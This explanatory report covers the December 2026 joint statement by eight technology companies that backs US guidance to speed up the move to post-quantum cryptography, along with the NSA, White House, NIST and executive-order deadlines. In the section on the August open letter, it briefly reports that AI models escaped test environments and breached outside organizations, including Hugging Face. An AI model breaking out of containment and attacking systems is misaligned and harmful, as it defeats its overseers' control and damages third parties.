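# The December 2026 joint statement by eight technology companies on post-quantum cryptography

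## Public-key cryptography and its post-quantum replacements

On December 2, 2026, eight technology companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle) issued a two-sentence joint statement backing a US government call to replace much of the internet's cryptography faster than planned (Anthropic, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, 2026). Hours earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026). The agency did not name the systems.

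The call concerns public-key cryptography, which lets two parties who have never met communicate securely over a network where anyone may be listening. The replacements are called post-quantum cryptography (PQC). *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), defines PQC as cryptosystems meant to withstand attack by future quantum computers. "Quantum" refers to the attacker's computer, and the algorithms themselves run on ordinary phones and servers.

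### One visit to a bank's website

When a customer opens a bank's website from a café, the browser and the bank's server share no secret yet, and everything they exchange passes through other people's equipment.

The two sides first need a shared key. In key agreement, each side picks a private number, computes a public value from it and sends that value to the other. Each then combines its own private number with the value it received, and both arrive at the same secret. An eavesdropper who copied both public values should have no practical way to compute that secret. An ordinary cipher such as AES then uses it to encrypt the password, the balance and the rest of the session. The public-key step takes a fraction of a second, but the privacy of the whole session depends on it.

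The second job of public-key cryptography is to verify who is at the other end, because a secret key is no use if it is shared with an impostor. A digital signature is a value that the holder of a private key computes from a message and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The bank's server presents a certificate, a small file that contains the bank's web address and public key and is signed by a company that browser makers trust. The server also signs the current exchange to prove that it holds the private key. The browser checks both signatures before it shows the page. Phones and laptops check software updates in much the same way.

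Engineers can upgrade key agreement and signatures separately. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade* (2026) describes connections that use post-quantum key agreement but still prove identity with an older type of certificate. An attacker who breaks the key agreement can read the session, and one who breaks the signature can impersonate the website.

### What RSA and elliptic curves rest on

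Most public-key cryptography has used two families of algorithms. The older is RSA, which relies on multiplying primes being much easier than factoring their product. Getting 3233 from 53 and 61 takes one multiplication, but finding those two primes from 3233 by trying 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on takes sixteen divisions.

The owner of an RSA key publishes the product of two primes but keeps the primes secret. With this toy key, anyone can encrypt the number 65 by raising it to the public exponent, 17, and taking the remainder after division by 3233, which is 2790. The owner decrypts 2790 by raising it to the private exponent, 2753, and taking the remainder after division by 3233, which is 65. To find 2753, the owner subtracts 1 from each prime, multiplies the results, 52 and 60, to get 3120, and then finds the number that, times 17, leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 3120. As far as anyone knows,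 an outsider who has only 3233 and 17 must factor 3233 before decrypting the message. To sign a message, the owner applies the private exponent, and anyone can check the result with the public one.

Real keys usually have 2048 bits, or 617 decimal digits, far too many to factor by trying primes in turn. The best published classical method, the number field sieve, is much faster but still far too slow for keys of that size. *Factorization of a 768-Bit RSA Modulus* reports using it to factor a 768-bit number on December 12, 2009. In September 2026 Eric Lu announced the factors of an 862-bit challenge number (Cook 2026, *New RSA number factored*), and on September 19 Stephen Weis factored an 896-bit number with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis 2026) gives the two primes, so anyone can check them by multiplication.

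According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Weis got that last result by using Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs), and the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. By the textbook formula for the sieve's running time, ignoring lower-order terms, factoring a 2048-bit number would take tens of billions of times as much work. Better engineering of a known method does not close a gap that large, but a better method might. AI has made some progress on methods too. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that the agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to cut the cost of attacks on keys of that outdated size. Keys of 2048 bits and above remained secure.

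The newer family is elliptic-curve cryptography (ECC). In ECC, an elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, where x and y are remainders modulo a large prime, together with a rule for adding two solutions, or "points", to get a third. Users agree on a starting point G. A private key is a number k, and the public key is kG, the result of adding G to itself k times. A computer can calculate kG quickly even when k has 256 bits, because it can double G repeatedly to get 2G, 4G, 8G and so on, and needs only a few hundred additions in total. Finding k from kG is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, and nobody has published a fast way to solve it for well-chosen curves.

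Key agreement then takes two messages. The browser picks a and sends aG, the bank picks b and sends bG, and both compute abG. ECC gives the same security as RSA with much smaller keys. *Tech giants join U.S. in urgent encryption warning* (Sabin and Olson, 2026) describes it as the default in modern browsers and smartphones. RSA and ECC together protect web traffic, private messages, online banking and cryptocurrency wallets.

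Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. A proof would have to rule out every possible method, including those no one has thought of yet. Sabin and Olson note that, in place of a proof, there is a record of decades in which human attempts to break these systems mostly failed. Many able people tried, so the record is real evidence, but it is evidence about those people and the tools they had. Bryan (2026), a philosopher, argues in *Is public-key encryption in danger of collapse?* that public-key encryption looks precarious once language models join the search. Bryan disclaims any expertise in number theory, but the worry does not depend on it, because a long run of human failures is weaker assurance that language models will fail too.

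### Security levels in bits

A cryptographic system has a security level of n bits if the best known attack takes about 2^n steps. On a good elliptic curve, the number of steps in the best published attacks is roughly the square root of the number of points. P-256, a widely used curve, has about 2^256 points, so it has counted as a 128-bit system. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) gives the same figure. RSA with 2048-bit keys is usually rated at about 112 bits.

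The scale is logarithmic, so each lost bit halves the work. A machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would need more than ten trillion years to take 2^128 of them. If somebody found a method that removed 40 bits, the same machine would finish in about ten years. A claim that someone has "weakened" an algorithm therefore means little without the number of bits lost, since a loss of three would interest specialists and a loss of sixty would be an emergency.

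### A quantum computer, or better mathematics

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found an algorithm that would factor large numbers quickly on a quantum computer, a machine that computes with quantum states in place of ordinary bits. The toy key shows the idea. Take the powers of 3 and keep only their remainders on division by 3233. They run 3, 9, 27, 81, 243, 729, 2187, 95 and so on, and at the 260th power they come back to 1 and start again. Halfway round, the 130th power leaves 794. The neighbors of 794 give the game away: 793 is 13 × 61, and 795 is 15 × 53. Each shares a prime with 3233, and a method known since Euclid extracts it at once. (Some starting numbers fail, 2 among them, and one simply tries another.)

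Every step in that recipe is easy on a laptop except finding the length of the cycle, which was 260 in the example. For a 2048-bit key, the cycle is too long for any ordinary computer to step through. A quantum computer would prepare a superposition of a vast range of exponents, compute all the remainders together, and use interference to cancel almost everything except information about the cycle's length. Multiples of a point on an elliptic curve also repeat, and a variant of the same procedure recovers k from kG. One machine would therefore break both families, which is why cryptographers call RSA and ECC quantum-vulnerable. AES and the SHA-2 family of hash functions would survive. Quantum Academy's *Quantum Risk to Public-Key and Symmetric Cryptography* (2026) explains that they lose only some security margin to a different quantum method, Grover's algorithm.

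A classical attack, one that runs on ordinary computers, would be a separate danger. A quantum attack requires a machine that is expensive and slow to build, but a new factoring method would fit in a few pages, and anyone who had them could use it on rented servers the same week. Sabin and Olson quote researchers at the AI research group Nightingale, who likened a practical break of this kind to "handing every internet attacker a large, working quantum computer". Sabin and Olson add that foreign governments would try to steal the method even if its discoverers behaved responsibly.

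The comparison applies to the worst case. Shor's algorithm breaks both RSA and ECC, but the two rest on different mathematical problems, so a classical advance against one might not break the other. The advance might also only weaken a system, in which case longer keys or larger curves could keep it secure for longer.

Moving to PQC addresses both dangers to RSA and ECC because it replaces those algorithms. New mathematics could still break the replacements, since the hardness of the problems they rely on is also an assumption.

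### The NIST standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first PQC standards in August 2024: ML-KEM for key agreement, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA belong to lattice cryptography, which is based on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that both rest on a problem called Module LWE, where LWE stands for "learning with errors". Suppose the secret is the pair x = 3, y = 5, and all arithmetic uses remainders modulo 17. Then 4x + 7y is 13 and 9x + 2y is 3. If the answers are published slightly wrong, as 14 and 2, solving the two equations by school algebra gives x = 5, y = 4, the wrong pair. With a few more noisy equations, a person could still find the right pair by testing all 289 possibilities. ML-KEM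 has between 512 and 1,024 unknowns, depending on the version, which is too many for anyone to test every possibility.

The "module" part means that the unknowns come in blocks with a regular algebraic structure. Ryan notes that this structure makes implementations more efficient and that the most practical attacks do not use it. According to CIRG, lattices without the structure are less efficient but may offer fewer avenues for attack. The cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) writes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the largest versions of the two standards, ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87, aim at the 256-bit security level.

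SLH-DSA needs only a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint that nobody knows how to reverse. In the simplest hash-based scheme, the signer picks secret values in advance and publishes their fingerprints. To sign a message, the signer reveals the secret values that correspond to it, and anyone can hash them and compare the results with the published fingerprints. Each set of secrets can be used for only one signature, so SLH-DSA uses trees to link an enormous number of sets to a single public key. Its signatures are large, but a breakthrough in attacking lattices would not weaken them because SLH-DSA doesn't use lattices.

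### Hybrids, and traffic recorded today

A newer algorithm has withstood fewer years of attempted attacks, but engineers can hedge against that risk with hybrid key agreement. The browser and the server run an old method and a new one side by side, typically an elliptic curve and ML-KEM, and combine the two resulting secrets into one key. An attacker has to break both methods. CIRG encourages hybrids that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and the extra overhead is modest. If a classical attack broke the elliptic curve, a hybrid connection would stay private, but its security would depend on ML-KEM alone.

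Key agreement came first in the migration away from quantum-vulnerable algorithms because eavesdroppers can already record encrypted sessions to decrypt later. Someone who records a session, including the public values at its start, can keep the recording until an attack exists, then recover the key and read everything. Upgrading the algorithms later does not protect sessions that have already been recorded. In its December 2 release, in a passage Tsai quotes, the NSA asserts that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose. The agency had warned in 2023 that the practice could be especially damaging for information that must stay secret for a long time. A medical record or an informant's name will still be sensitive in ten years, when a stolen card number may be worthless.

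The threat to signatures differs in timing from the threat to encryption. An attacker who learns to forge signatures in 2030 cannot go back and impersonate a bank in 2026, but long-lived keys are at risk. For example, a router that ships with a fixed RSA key for checking updates will accept a forged update once forging becomes possible. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a resource page of October 2026, calls the threat to encryption "Harvest Now, Decrypt Later" and the threat to signatures "Trust Now, Forge Later".

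Most engineers could reasonably postpone replacing signatures while the expected attacker was a quantum computer some years away, and Ryan found ML-DSA much less common in protocols than ML-KEM for that reason. A classical attack would remove the waiting period, since anyone who had the method could forge signatures immediately. After the NSA's announcement, Valsorda still puts confidentiality first but now also treats post-quantum signatures as current work.

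## The eight companies' statement and its late-night release

The joint statement of December 2 is two sentences and 54 words long. Anthropic published it under the names of all eight companies. In the first sentence, the companies "strongly support the guidance issued by the U.S. government", which they describe as urging organizations to "move to the algorithms in" the NIST PQC standards and to "accelerate the migration as soon as possible". In the second, they add that they are "working to support organizations and governments in implementing this change across the internet". OpenAI published the same words under the same title on its own site.

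### The endorsement

In the first sentence of their statement, the companies "support" the government's call for faster migration rather than issuing their own. Most of the coverage missed this distinction. Alspach (2026), for example, wrote in *Tech Giants Back Push To 'Accelerate' Post-Quantum Encryption Shift* that the companies "are urging an acceleration". The difference is small in practice, because companies that strongly support the advice also want it followed. But the judgment that migration must go faster and the reasons for it come from the government, and the companies offer no reasons of their own.

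US agencies issued more than one document that day. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) distinguishes a joint statement by the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House cyber office from an NSA press release for the owners of national security systems, which handle classified or military information. The companies' link leads to CISA's copy of the joint statement, so "the guidance" they endorsed is the advice for industry at large, not the NSA's instructions for national security systems.

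The link is also the statement's only connection to AI. The 54 words don't include "AI" or "artificial intelligence", and they refer to quantum computers only through the word "post-quantum". A reader who didn't follow the link could take the statement for routine advice about a machine that nobody has built yet. On the linked page, the agencies mention discoveries by AI companies and assure readers that there is no "immediate and widespread threat".

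The companies endorsed "the algorithms" in the NIST standards, which cover signatures as well as key agreement. An organization that adopted ML-KEM but kept its old certificates would therefore have done only part of what they support. The companies did not name an algorithm or key size, mention hybrids, or suggest whether to start with signatures or key agreement. Their endorsement does not cover post-quantum schemes outside the NIST standards.

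ML-KEM and ML-DSA are both based on lattices, and Anthropic had published research on lattice cryptography on November 30. Two days later it signed a recommendation to adopt those algorithms faster, so it evidently did not regard its own results as a reason to avoid the algorithms.

Read literally, the statement asks organizations to start speeding up their move to post-quantum cryptography "as soon as possible," but it sets no date for finishing. A company that moved its completion date from 2035 to 2034 this month would have complied. The eight companies did not adopt either of two firmer dates. The executive order discussed in Cloudflare's *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone* requires federal contractors to meet the government's post-quantum standards by the end of 2030, and Cloudflare had already set 2029 as the target for its own systems.

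### The undertaking, such as it is

Only the statement's second sentence concerns the companies' own conduct, and it describes, in the present tense, work already in progress. Cloudflare says post-quantum encryption for the websites and APIs on its network dates to 2022, so the sentence was true of that company four years before it signed. The sentence would also remain true if none of the eight companies changed their plans after December 2.

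The joint statement describes work to help others, but doesn't mention the state of the companies' own systems or when work on them will be finished. In a real undertaking, for example, a browser maker could have named the month after which its browser will reject old-style certificates, or a cloud company could have promised ML-KEM on all its services by a certain date, with quarterly figures until then. The statement contains no deadline, budget, progress figures or way for outsiders to check progress, and it doesn't identify the algorithms at risk. Individual signatories have published some of this information elsewhere, but the eight have not done so jointly.

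The sentence is broad in one respect, because the companies refer to "governments" and to change "across the internet", although the guidance they endorse comes from one country.

How much the signatures count as evidence depends on what the signatories knew. Political Wire's *Eight Tech Giants Make Urgent AI Encryption Warning* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Sabin and Olson reported that the companies' call followed private briefings on AI-driven discoveries. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed that his company had received one. If all eight companies had seen the withheld findings, their agreement would be valuable evidence, since it would be the informed view of some of the largest engineering organizations in the world. But the passage does not identify who attended the briefings. Some of the signatories may also be the same AI companies that reported the findings,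 in which case their support would not be independent confirmation.

### The signatories and what each controls

The eight companies are important more for the systems they run than for their statement. Each has a role in the visit to a bank's website described in the previous section.

| Company | What it controls | Place in the visit to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | iPhones, Macs, the Safari browser | Customer's end |
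| Google | Chrome, Android, a large cloud, the Gemini models | Either end |
| Microsoft | Windows, the Edge browser, the Azure cloud | Either end |
| Amazon | Amazon Web Services, a cloud with its own content delivery | Bank's end |
| Cloudflare | A content delivery network | Bank's end, in front of the bank's own server |
| Oracle | Databases, a cloud, the Java platform | Bank's end, behind the website |
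| Anthropic | The Claude models | None, unless the bank uses them |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and the GPT models | None, unless the bank uses them |

A browser and a server can use ML-KEM only if both support it. If only the browser does, the two fall back on an elliptic curve, and the page loads as usual without the customer noticing. Whoever upgrades first gets no protection until the other side follows, which gives both a good reason to wait. The eight companies can remove much of that reason because between them they supply both sides. Sharon Goldberg, a senior director of product management at Cloudflare, described the task in Yellow's *Cloudflare Follows Google, Sets 2029 Deadline To Go Quantum-Proof*: "we only need to upgrade the TLS client and the TLS server". TLS is the protocol in which browser and server agree on their key, and the client here is the browser. When a customer with an iPhone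 visits a bank that uses Cloudflare, Apple and Cloudflare can make that upgrade without asking the customer or the bank to do anything.

A content delivery network such as Cloudflare answers visitors to a bank's website from servers near them, then fetches whatever those servers lack from the bank's own machine over a second connection. Cloudflare controls only one end of each connection, so it needs the browser maker's cooperation on the first and the bank's on the second.

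Signatures are harder, as Goldberg also said, and the browser makers' agreement matters more here. A post-quantum certificate will protect the bank from impostors only once browsers stop accepting the old kind. Until then, an attacker who can forge an old-style signature can present an old-style certificate. A browser maker that stopped accepting old certificates alone would cut its users off from every website that had not upgraded, and many of those users would switch to a rival browser. Apple, Google and Microsoft make the browsers that most people use and decide which certificate issuers their software trusts. If they moved together, websites would have to follow. The joint statement does not commit them to do so, but they have now said publicly that they want the same outcome.

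The eight companies do not include Mozilla, which makes Firefox, or the makers of routers, payment terminals and hospital equipment. Old algorithms tend to survive longest in such devices because somebody has to visit or replace each one. The signatories can change a large part of the web by shipping updates, but they cannot do much about a router with a fixed RSA key. Alspach reports that many security experts expect the transition to take most organizations several years, and that the people who would have to do the work are already busy with AI. For a security manager in that position, the list of signatories may be the most useful part of the statement, because it is easier to request money to replace working cryptography when the suppliers of the company's laptops, cloud and database have all signed the same advice.

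Five of the eight signatories also have a commercial reason to welcome the guidance. They offer cloud services or delivery networks that handle the cryptography, and putting old systems on or behind one of these is one easy way for a customer to migrate. This does little to explain why the companies welcomed the guidance within hours of its release.

### The night of December 2

Oreskovic (2026), in *Amazon, Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic and other top AI and tech companies urge*, reports that the agencies issued their advisory "earlier on Wednesday" and the companies released their statement "late Wednesday". The gap was long enough for Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, to quote a telephone interview held that day about the NSA's warning.

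Anthropic's page helps narrow down when the statement was released. The page is dated December 2, and its code gives the publication time as midnight UTC at the start of that day. That cannot be the real time, because the guidance did not exist yet; the time was simply left at zero. The code also shows that the page was last changed at 03:17 UTC on December 3, which was 10:17 pm on December 2 in Washington and 7:17 pm in California. The statement may have gone up then, earlier if the 10:17 change was a correction, or a little later if Anthropic prepared the page before making it public. It was out by 1:48 am in Washington, when Sabin and Olson published their report.

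Reuters called the statement an "extraordinary late-night call", in a report quoted by Slashdot's *US Tech Companies Tell Organizations To Migrate To Advanced Encryption ASAP* (2026). AppleInsider's *Apple, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic all urge adoption of post-quantum encryption* (2026) places the release "very late on Wednesday night". Both descriptions fit the 10:17 time stamp if it is in Washington time, since Reuters datelined its story there. It was early evening on the West Coast, where all the companies except Oracle have their headquarters.

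No signatory has publicly explained why the statement came out late at night. It may simply be that the agencies published on a Wednesday in Washington, eight companies then had to approve a common text, and people in California and Seattle finished at the end of their working day. The companies might equally have agreed on the text beforehand and waited for the government to publish first, and the reported briefings make this quite possible. Either way, the timing is weak evidence of how serious the withheld findings are.

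Somebody coordinated the release. TVP World's *'Do not ignore this'* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Cloudflare and Google posted "nearly identical messages", and Microsoft confirmed to Reuters that it had signed. It is not public who drafted the text or who invited the other signatories.

The time of day also explains why the statement has two dates. The companies released it once, at 10:17 pm on Wednesday, December 2, in Washington, when it was already Thursday morning in Europe and Asia. Most American reporters published after midnight. Deccan Chronicle's *Tech Giants Warns World To Adopt Advanced Encryption As AI Advances* (2026) carries a Reuters story from Thursday afternoon in India. The Associated Press report has caused more confusion. The version in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026) opens with "Dec. 3", says that the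 companies issued a "rare joint statement", and mentions Wednesday only in connection with the NSA, so a reader could easily conclude that the companies waited a day.

The eight companies' statement is easy to confuse with two others from the same month. The agencies called their December 2 text a joint statement, and on December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI published another joint statement about cryptography, which Soghoian describes and the other six companies did not sign.

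### The open letter of August 27

The Associated Press, Oreskovic and AppleInsider all called the companies' statement "rare". It was unusual for a small group of rivals to recommend one specific technical change, but at least seven of the eight had signed a common text less than fourteen weeks earlier. That open letter, "A Call for Collective Action on Cyber Defense", appeared on OpenAI's site on August 27, 2026. QNu Labs (2026), a company that sells quantum-security products, counted 116 signatories. The Reuters reporter Raphael Satter named OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Cloudflare and Oracle among them, along with banks, card networks and carmakers. Apple does not appear in Satter's partial list.

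The August letter grew out of a different concern. According to the German broadcaster DW, OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its models had escaped a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. Anthropic then checked its own records and found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken out of a test and breached an outside organization. Hugging Face signed the August letter too. The danger in these cases was AI that breaks into computers, usually through software faults or careless configuration. By contrast, a mathematical weakness in RSA or an elliptic curve would remain even if every program that used the algorithm were free of bugs.

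The open letter's signatories wrote that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread" "in the coming months" and that defenders had "a limited window". Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) quotes the latter phrase and mentions hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. The letter is much longer than the December statement. Engadget's *OpenAI, Google and dozens of other companies publish open letter* lists its three principles: accept that "status quo security won't be enough", give more defenders AI that is good at cybersecurity, and "mobilize a collective response". The letter then suggests actions for organizations, governments, the technology and security industry, and AI companies.

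Despite the letter's length, QNu Labs found no binding commitments, deadlines or spending targets in it. QNu Labs could gain business if readers find the letter inadequate, but its description fits the principles that Engadget lists. It also pointed out the letter's awkward admission, by the companies building the most capable models, that those models leave defenders less time. The same companies' December statement did not mention AI, although that day the government attributed new weaknesses in cryptography to AI companies' discoveries.

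Neither document is binding, but compliance with the December request is much easier to test. Anyone with a laptop can connect to a signatory's website and see whether the server will agree on a key using ML-KEM and which kind of signature its certificate has. There is no obvious comparable test for whether a hundred companies have mobilized a collective response.

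## The government guidance that the companies endorsed

The joint statement links to guidance issued jointly on December 2 by the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the NSA and CISA. The guidance is for industry and the public and is not binding. The binding rules are older and appear in a June 2026 executive order and in the requirements for national security systems. In a separate release on December 2, the NSA pressed operators to meet those requirements. NIST, whose standards the companies named, published its own statement a day later.

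### The three-agency statement

The agencies had published their texts by early afternoon. Valsorda quoted them in a post time-stamped 2:03 pm Washington time, about eight hours before the last change to Anthropic's page.

Much of the three-agency statement concerns American leadership in "Super Intelligence" (SI), the administration's term for advanced AI. The argument about cryptography takes only a few sentences. The agencies write that the newest models can solve very hard, previously unsolved mathematical problems, and that this ability has "real implications" for cryptographic systems. They don't state the connection, which is that public-key cryptography depends on mathematical problems nobody knows how to solve quickly. The argument is reasonable, but it applies to lattice problems as much as to factoring, so by itself it is a reason to make algorithms easy to replace, whatever the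 replacement.

The agencies report that American SI companies have made discoveries that weaken "some cryptography currently in use". Hurst (2026), who has worked on migrations of this kind, points out in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that the agencies don't name the affected algorithms, the security margin lost or the resources an attack would need. Hurst also leaves open whether Anthropic's lattice research prompted the statement. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, find this unclear too, but note two details that count against a connection: the NSA referred to companies in the plural, and it left the lattice-based standards unchanged in its guidance.

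The agencies then reassure readers that, in their "current assessment", recent SI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". They reached this view "in consultation with these technology companies", meaning the ones that had reported the discoveries. Those companies presumably understand the findings better than anyone, but their agreement is not an outside check.

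The agencies ask industry, in general terms, to work with the government to "expeditiously upgrade" digital infrastructure. The most important reason they give is the "inevitable widespread use of SI capabilities, including by cybercriminals and our adversaries". If criminals and foreign governments get comparable models, they may find the same weaknesses, and keeping the findings secret would only give industry and the government more time to upgrade.

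### The NSA's instructions for national security systems

The NSA's press release and the accompanying advisory, *Immediate Actions to Push Toward Post-Quantum*, are written for a narrower audience of people who own, run or supply national security systems.

Operators are to begin with an inventory of the algorithms each system uses for key agreement, signatures and certificates. They then look for any that are on neither of two approved lists, the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite (CNSA) 2.0 and its predecessor, CNSA 1.0. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, quotes the NSA's examples of what to look for. They include DSA, an old signature standard; EdDSA, a newer signature scheme that many administrators use to log in to servers; and the usual elliptic-curve methods with any curve except P-384 and P-521. The last example covers P-256, although the NSA does not name it.

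Matishak and Martin report that operators must find and remove these methods, some of which are widely used to secure websites, sign software and run cryptocurrencies. They add that the NSA does not describe any of the methods as broken or weakened, and that none had been approved for national security systems. Garrett says the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm from each broad family, so leaving one out is not a judgment on its security. Outside cryptographers have nevertheless treated the list as a clue to the withheld findings.

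CNSA 2.0 is the list of algorithms that operators must eventually follow. In slides from March 2026, Stern (2026), who leads the NSA's work on quantum resistance, lists its general-purpose algorithms as AES-256, SHA-384 or SHA-512, ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87. The suite also allows two hash-based schemes, LMS and XMSS, for signing software and firmware. CNSA 2.0 is narrower than what the eight companies endorsed. It excludes SLH-DSA, which is a NIST standard, and a bank that adopted the middle-sized ML-KEM-768 would be following the companies' advice but would not meet the NSA's rule.

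The suite also depends heavily on lattices. If somebody broke lattice cryptography, the hash-based firmware signatures would survive, but CNSA 2.0 would have no post-quantum method of key agreement left. Eight months before Anthropic published its lattice results, Stern did not expect any major revisions to the list during the transition. In its December release, the NSA still told operators to prioritize CNSA 2.0.

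*Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) quotes the NSA telling operators who can't yet use PQC to use the strongest approved classical option. They can turn to the older list, CNSA 1.0, which dates from 2015 and allows RSA keys of at least 3072 bits and the curve P-384. The NSA sets the same two as the minimum for new roots, the certificates at the top of a chain of trust, and adds in a footnote that some old equipment may need 2048-bit RSA. None of these would withstand an attack by a quantum computer, so operators who take this route will have to migrate twice.

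The NSA also made a concession on hybrids, telling operators who need hybrid key agreement to follow the internet standard RFC 10024. Valsorda reads this as permission to use the most widely available hybrid, which combines the curve X25519 with ML-KEM-768, and says it contradicts all the agency's previous recommendations. If that reading is right, the NSA is accepting this hybrid because most software already supports it, even though neither half meets CNSA 2.0.

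### How fast "immediately" can be

Operators can't do most of this immediately. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) describes six steps, beginning with the inventory. Operators can make some configuration changes the same day, such as switching off weak options in TLS, but other steps depend on earlier work. An agency can't issue new certificates until it has set up the authorities that sign them, and it can't retire the old ones until every device that relies on them accepts the new ones. The think tank's analyst, Mark Dalton, expects the whole list to take months to years, which he found odd given the urgent headline. He advises reading "immediate" as an instruction to start now, because trying to finish everything at once would cause outages.

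Firmware, the software built into a device, is the hardest case because the manufacturer may have fixed both the key that checks updates and the checking algorithm in the hardware. The NSA warns that such equipment may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, so it wants buyers to put the requirement in the contract. Hurst suggests that a buyer ask the vendor to demonstrate how to change the algorithm. If that would require replacing the circuit board, the buyer can still choose another product.

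The NSA also wants buyers to favor validated products. Government buyers need cryptographic software with a validation certificate under a federal standard called FIPS 140-3. According to the R Street Institute, only 16 implementations of PQC had one as of September.

On October 1, 2026, the NSA reminded suppliers of Committee on National Security Systems Policy 15, which makes CNSA 2.0 compulsory. From 2027, all new commercial equipment for national security systems must be "capable of supporting" quantum-resistant algorithms, and by 2030 operators must phase out older equipment that can't support them. The December advisory reinforces this policy. It came 30 days before the first date, January 1, as Otto (2026) noted in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Otto writes that new purchases must "use" the algorithms from that day, which is stricter than the October wording,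 since a radio that shipped with ML-KEM installed but switched off would still be capable of supporting it.

The NSA had been shortening its timetable before any AI company reported a discovery. When the agency introduced CNSA 2.0 in September 2022, it aimed for full implementation by 2035, according to Nextgov's *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035* (2022).

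### Executive Order 14412

For most of the government, which doesn't run national security systems, the main document is Executive Order 14412, "Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks", which President Donald Trump signed in June 2026. An executive order binds federal agencies. It affects private companies mainly through what agencies buy, so the order's deadline for federal contractors, the end of 2030, matters to technology companies.

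Reports of the order's other dates conflict. Otto writes that it moved the deadline for completing the federal transition from 2035 to 2030. According to Matishak and Martin, agencies have until 2035 to finish, but must move their high-value assets and high-impact systems to post-quantum key agreement by 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by 2031. The more detailed account is probably right, and it explains Otto's date, since 2030 is the first major deadline. An ordinary system, such as a parks department's booking site, has four years left under Otto's account and nine under Matishak and Martin's.

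The order puts key agreement a year before signatures. That sequence makes more sense as a defense against a future quantum computer than against a classical attack that somebody may already have.

An order does not guarantee that agencies will meet its deadline. Hurst recalls the federal migration to DNSSEC, which uses digital signatures to protect the lookup of internet addresses. The White House budget office set a deadline of December 2009, and agencies had guidance and a pilot project to practice on. Nearly seventeen years later, NIST's public scans still find federal domains without signatures. The budget office has also issued a memorandum on the post-quantum migration. As Dalton remarks in the R Street Institute's analysis, an agency that needed the NSA's December advisory to start its inventory had already ignored both that memorandum and the order.

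In December the three agencies said the administration had "further accelerated this effort" since June as AI advanced, but they gave no earlier date.

### NIST's statement and its retirement dates

NIST published its statement at 5:33 pm on December 3. The institute writes the standards that civilian agencies must use and that much of private industry adopts by choice, so its opinion of the replacements matters more than anyone else's in government. NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". This answers the worry that organizations would rush from one weak system to another, but it doesn't address the security of RSA or elliptic curves.

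NIST then asked organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned transition, beginning with high-risk and critical systems. It also said that it and the cryptography community should re-evaluate their projections, because AI is producing ever better tools for analysis. It asked for this work to be done "with both urgency and care".

Shorter projections would put pressure on NIST's retirement dates. In a draft transition plan of November 2024, NIST proposed to deprecate quantum-vulnerable algorithms at the 112-bit security level, including 2048-bit RSA, after 2030. Organizations may keep using a deprecated algorithm but must accept the risk. After 2035, NIST would disallow every quantum-vulnerable public-key algorithm. P-256 counts as a 128-bit system, so under the draft it would keep full approval five years longer than 2048-bit RSA. In its December guidance, the NSA reverses this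 order, tolerating 2048-bit RSA on old equipment and telling operators to look for P-256.

| Date | What has to happen | Who it applies to | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | New commercial equipment can run quantum-resistant algorithms | National security systems | CNSS Policy 15 |
| 2030 | Equipment that can't run them is gone | National security systems | CNSS Policy 15 |
| 2030 | Post-quantum key agreement on the most important systems | Federal agencies | Executive Order 14412 |
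| End of 2030 | Contractors meet the government's post-quantum standards | Federal contractors | Executive Order 14412 |
| After 2030 | 2048-bit RSA and other 112-bit algorithms lose full approval | Users of NIST standards | NIST draft, 2024 |
| 2031 | Post-quantum signatures on the most important systems | Federal agencies | Executive Order 14412 |
| 2035 | Migration complete | Federal agencies | Executive Order 14412 |
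| After 2035 | No quantum-vulnerable public-key algorithms | Users of NIST standards | NIST draft, 2024 |

Officials set all these dates before the December announcement. If the withheld findings lead to a practical attack, it could arrive well before most of those dates.

### "Significant" but not "immediate and widespread"

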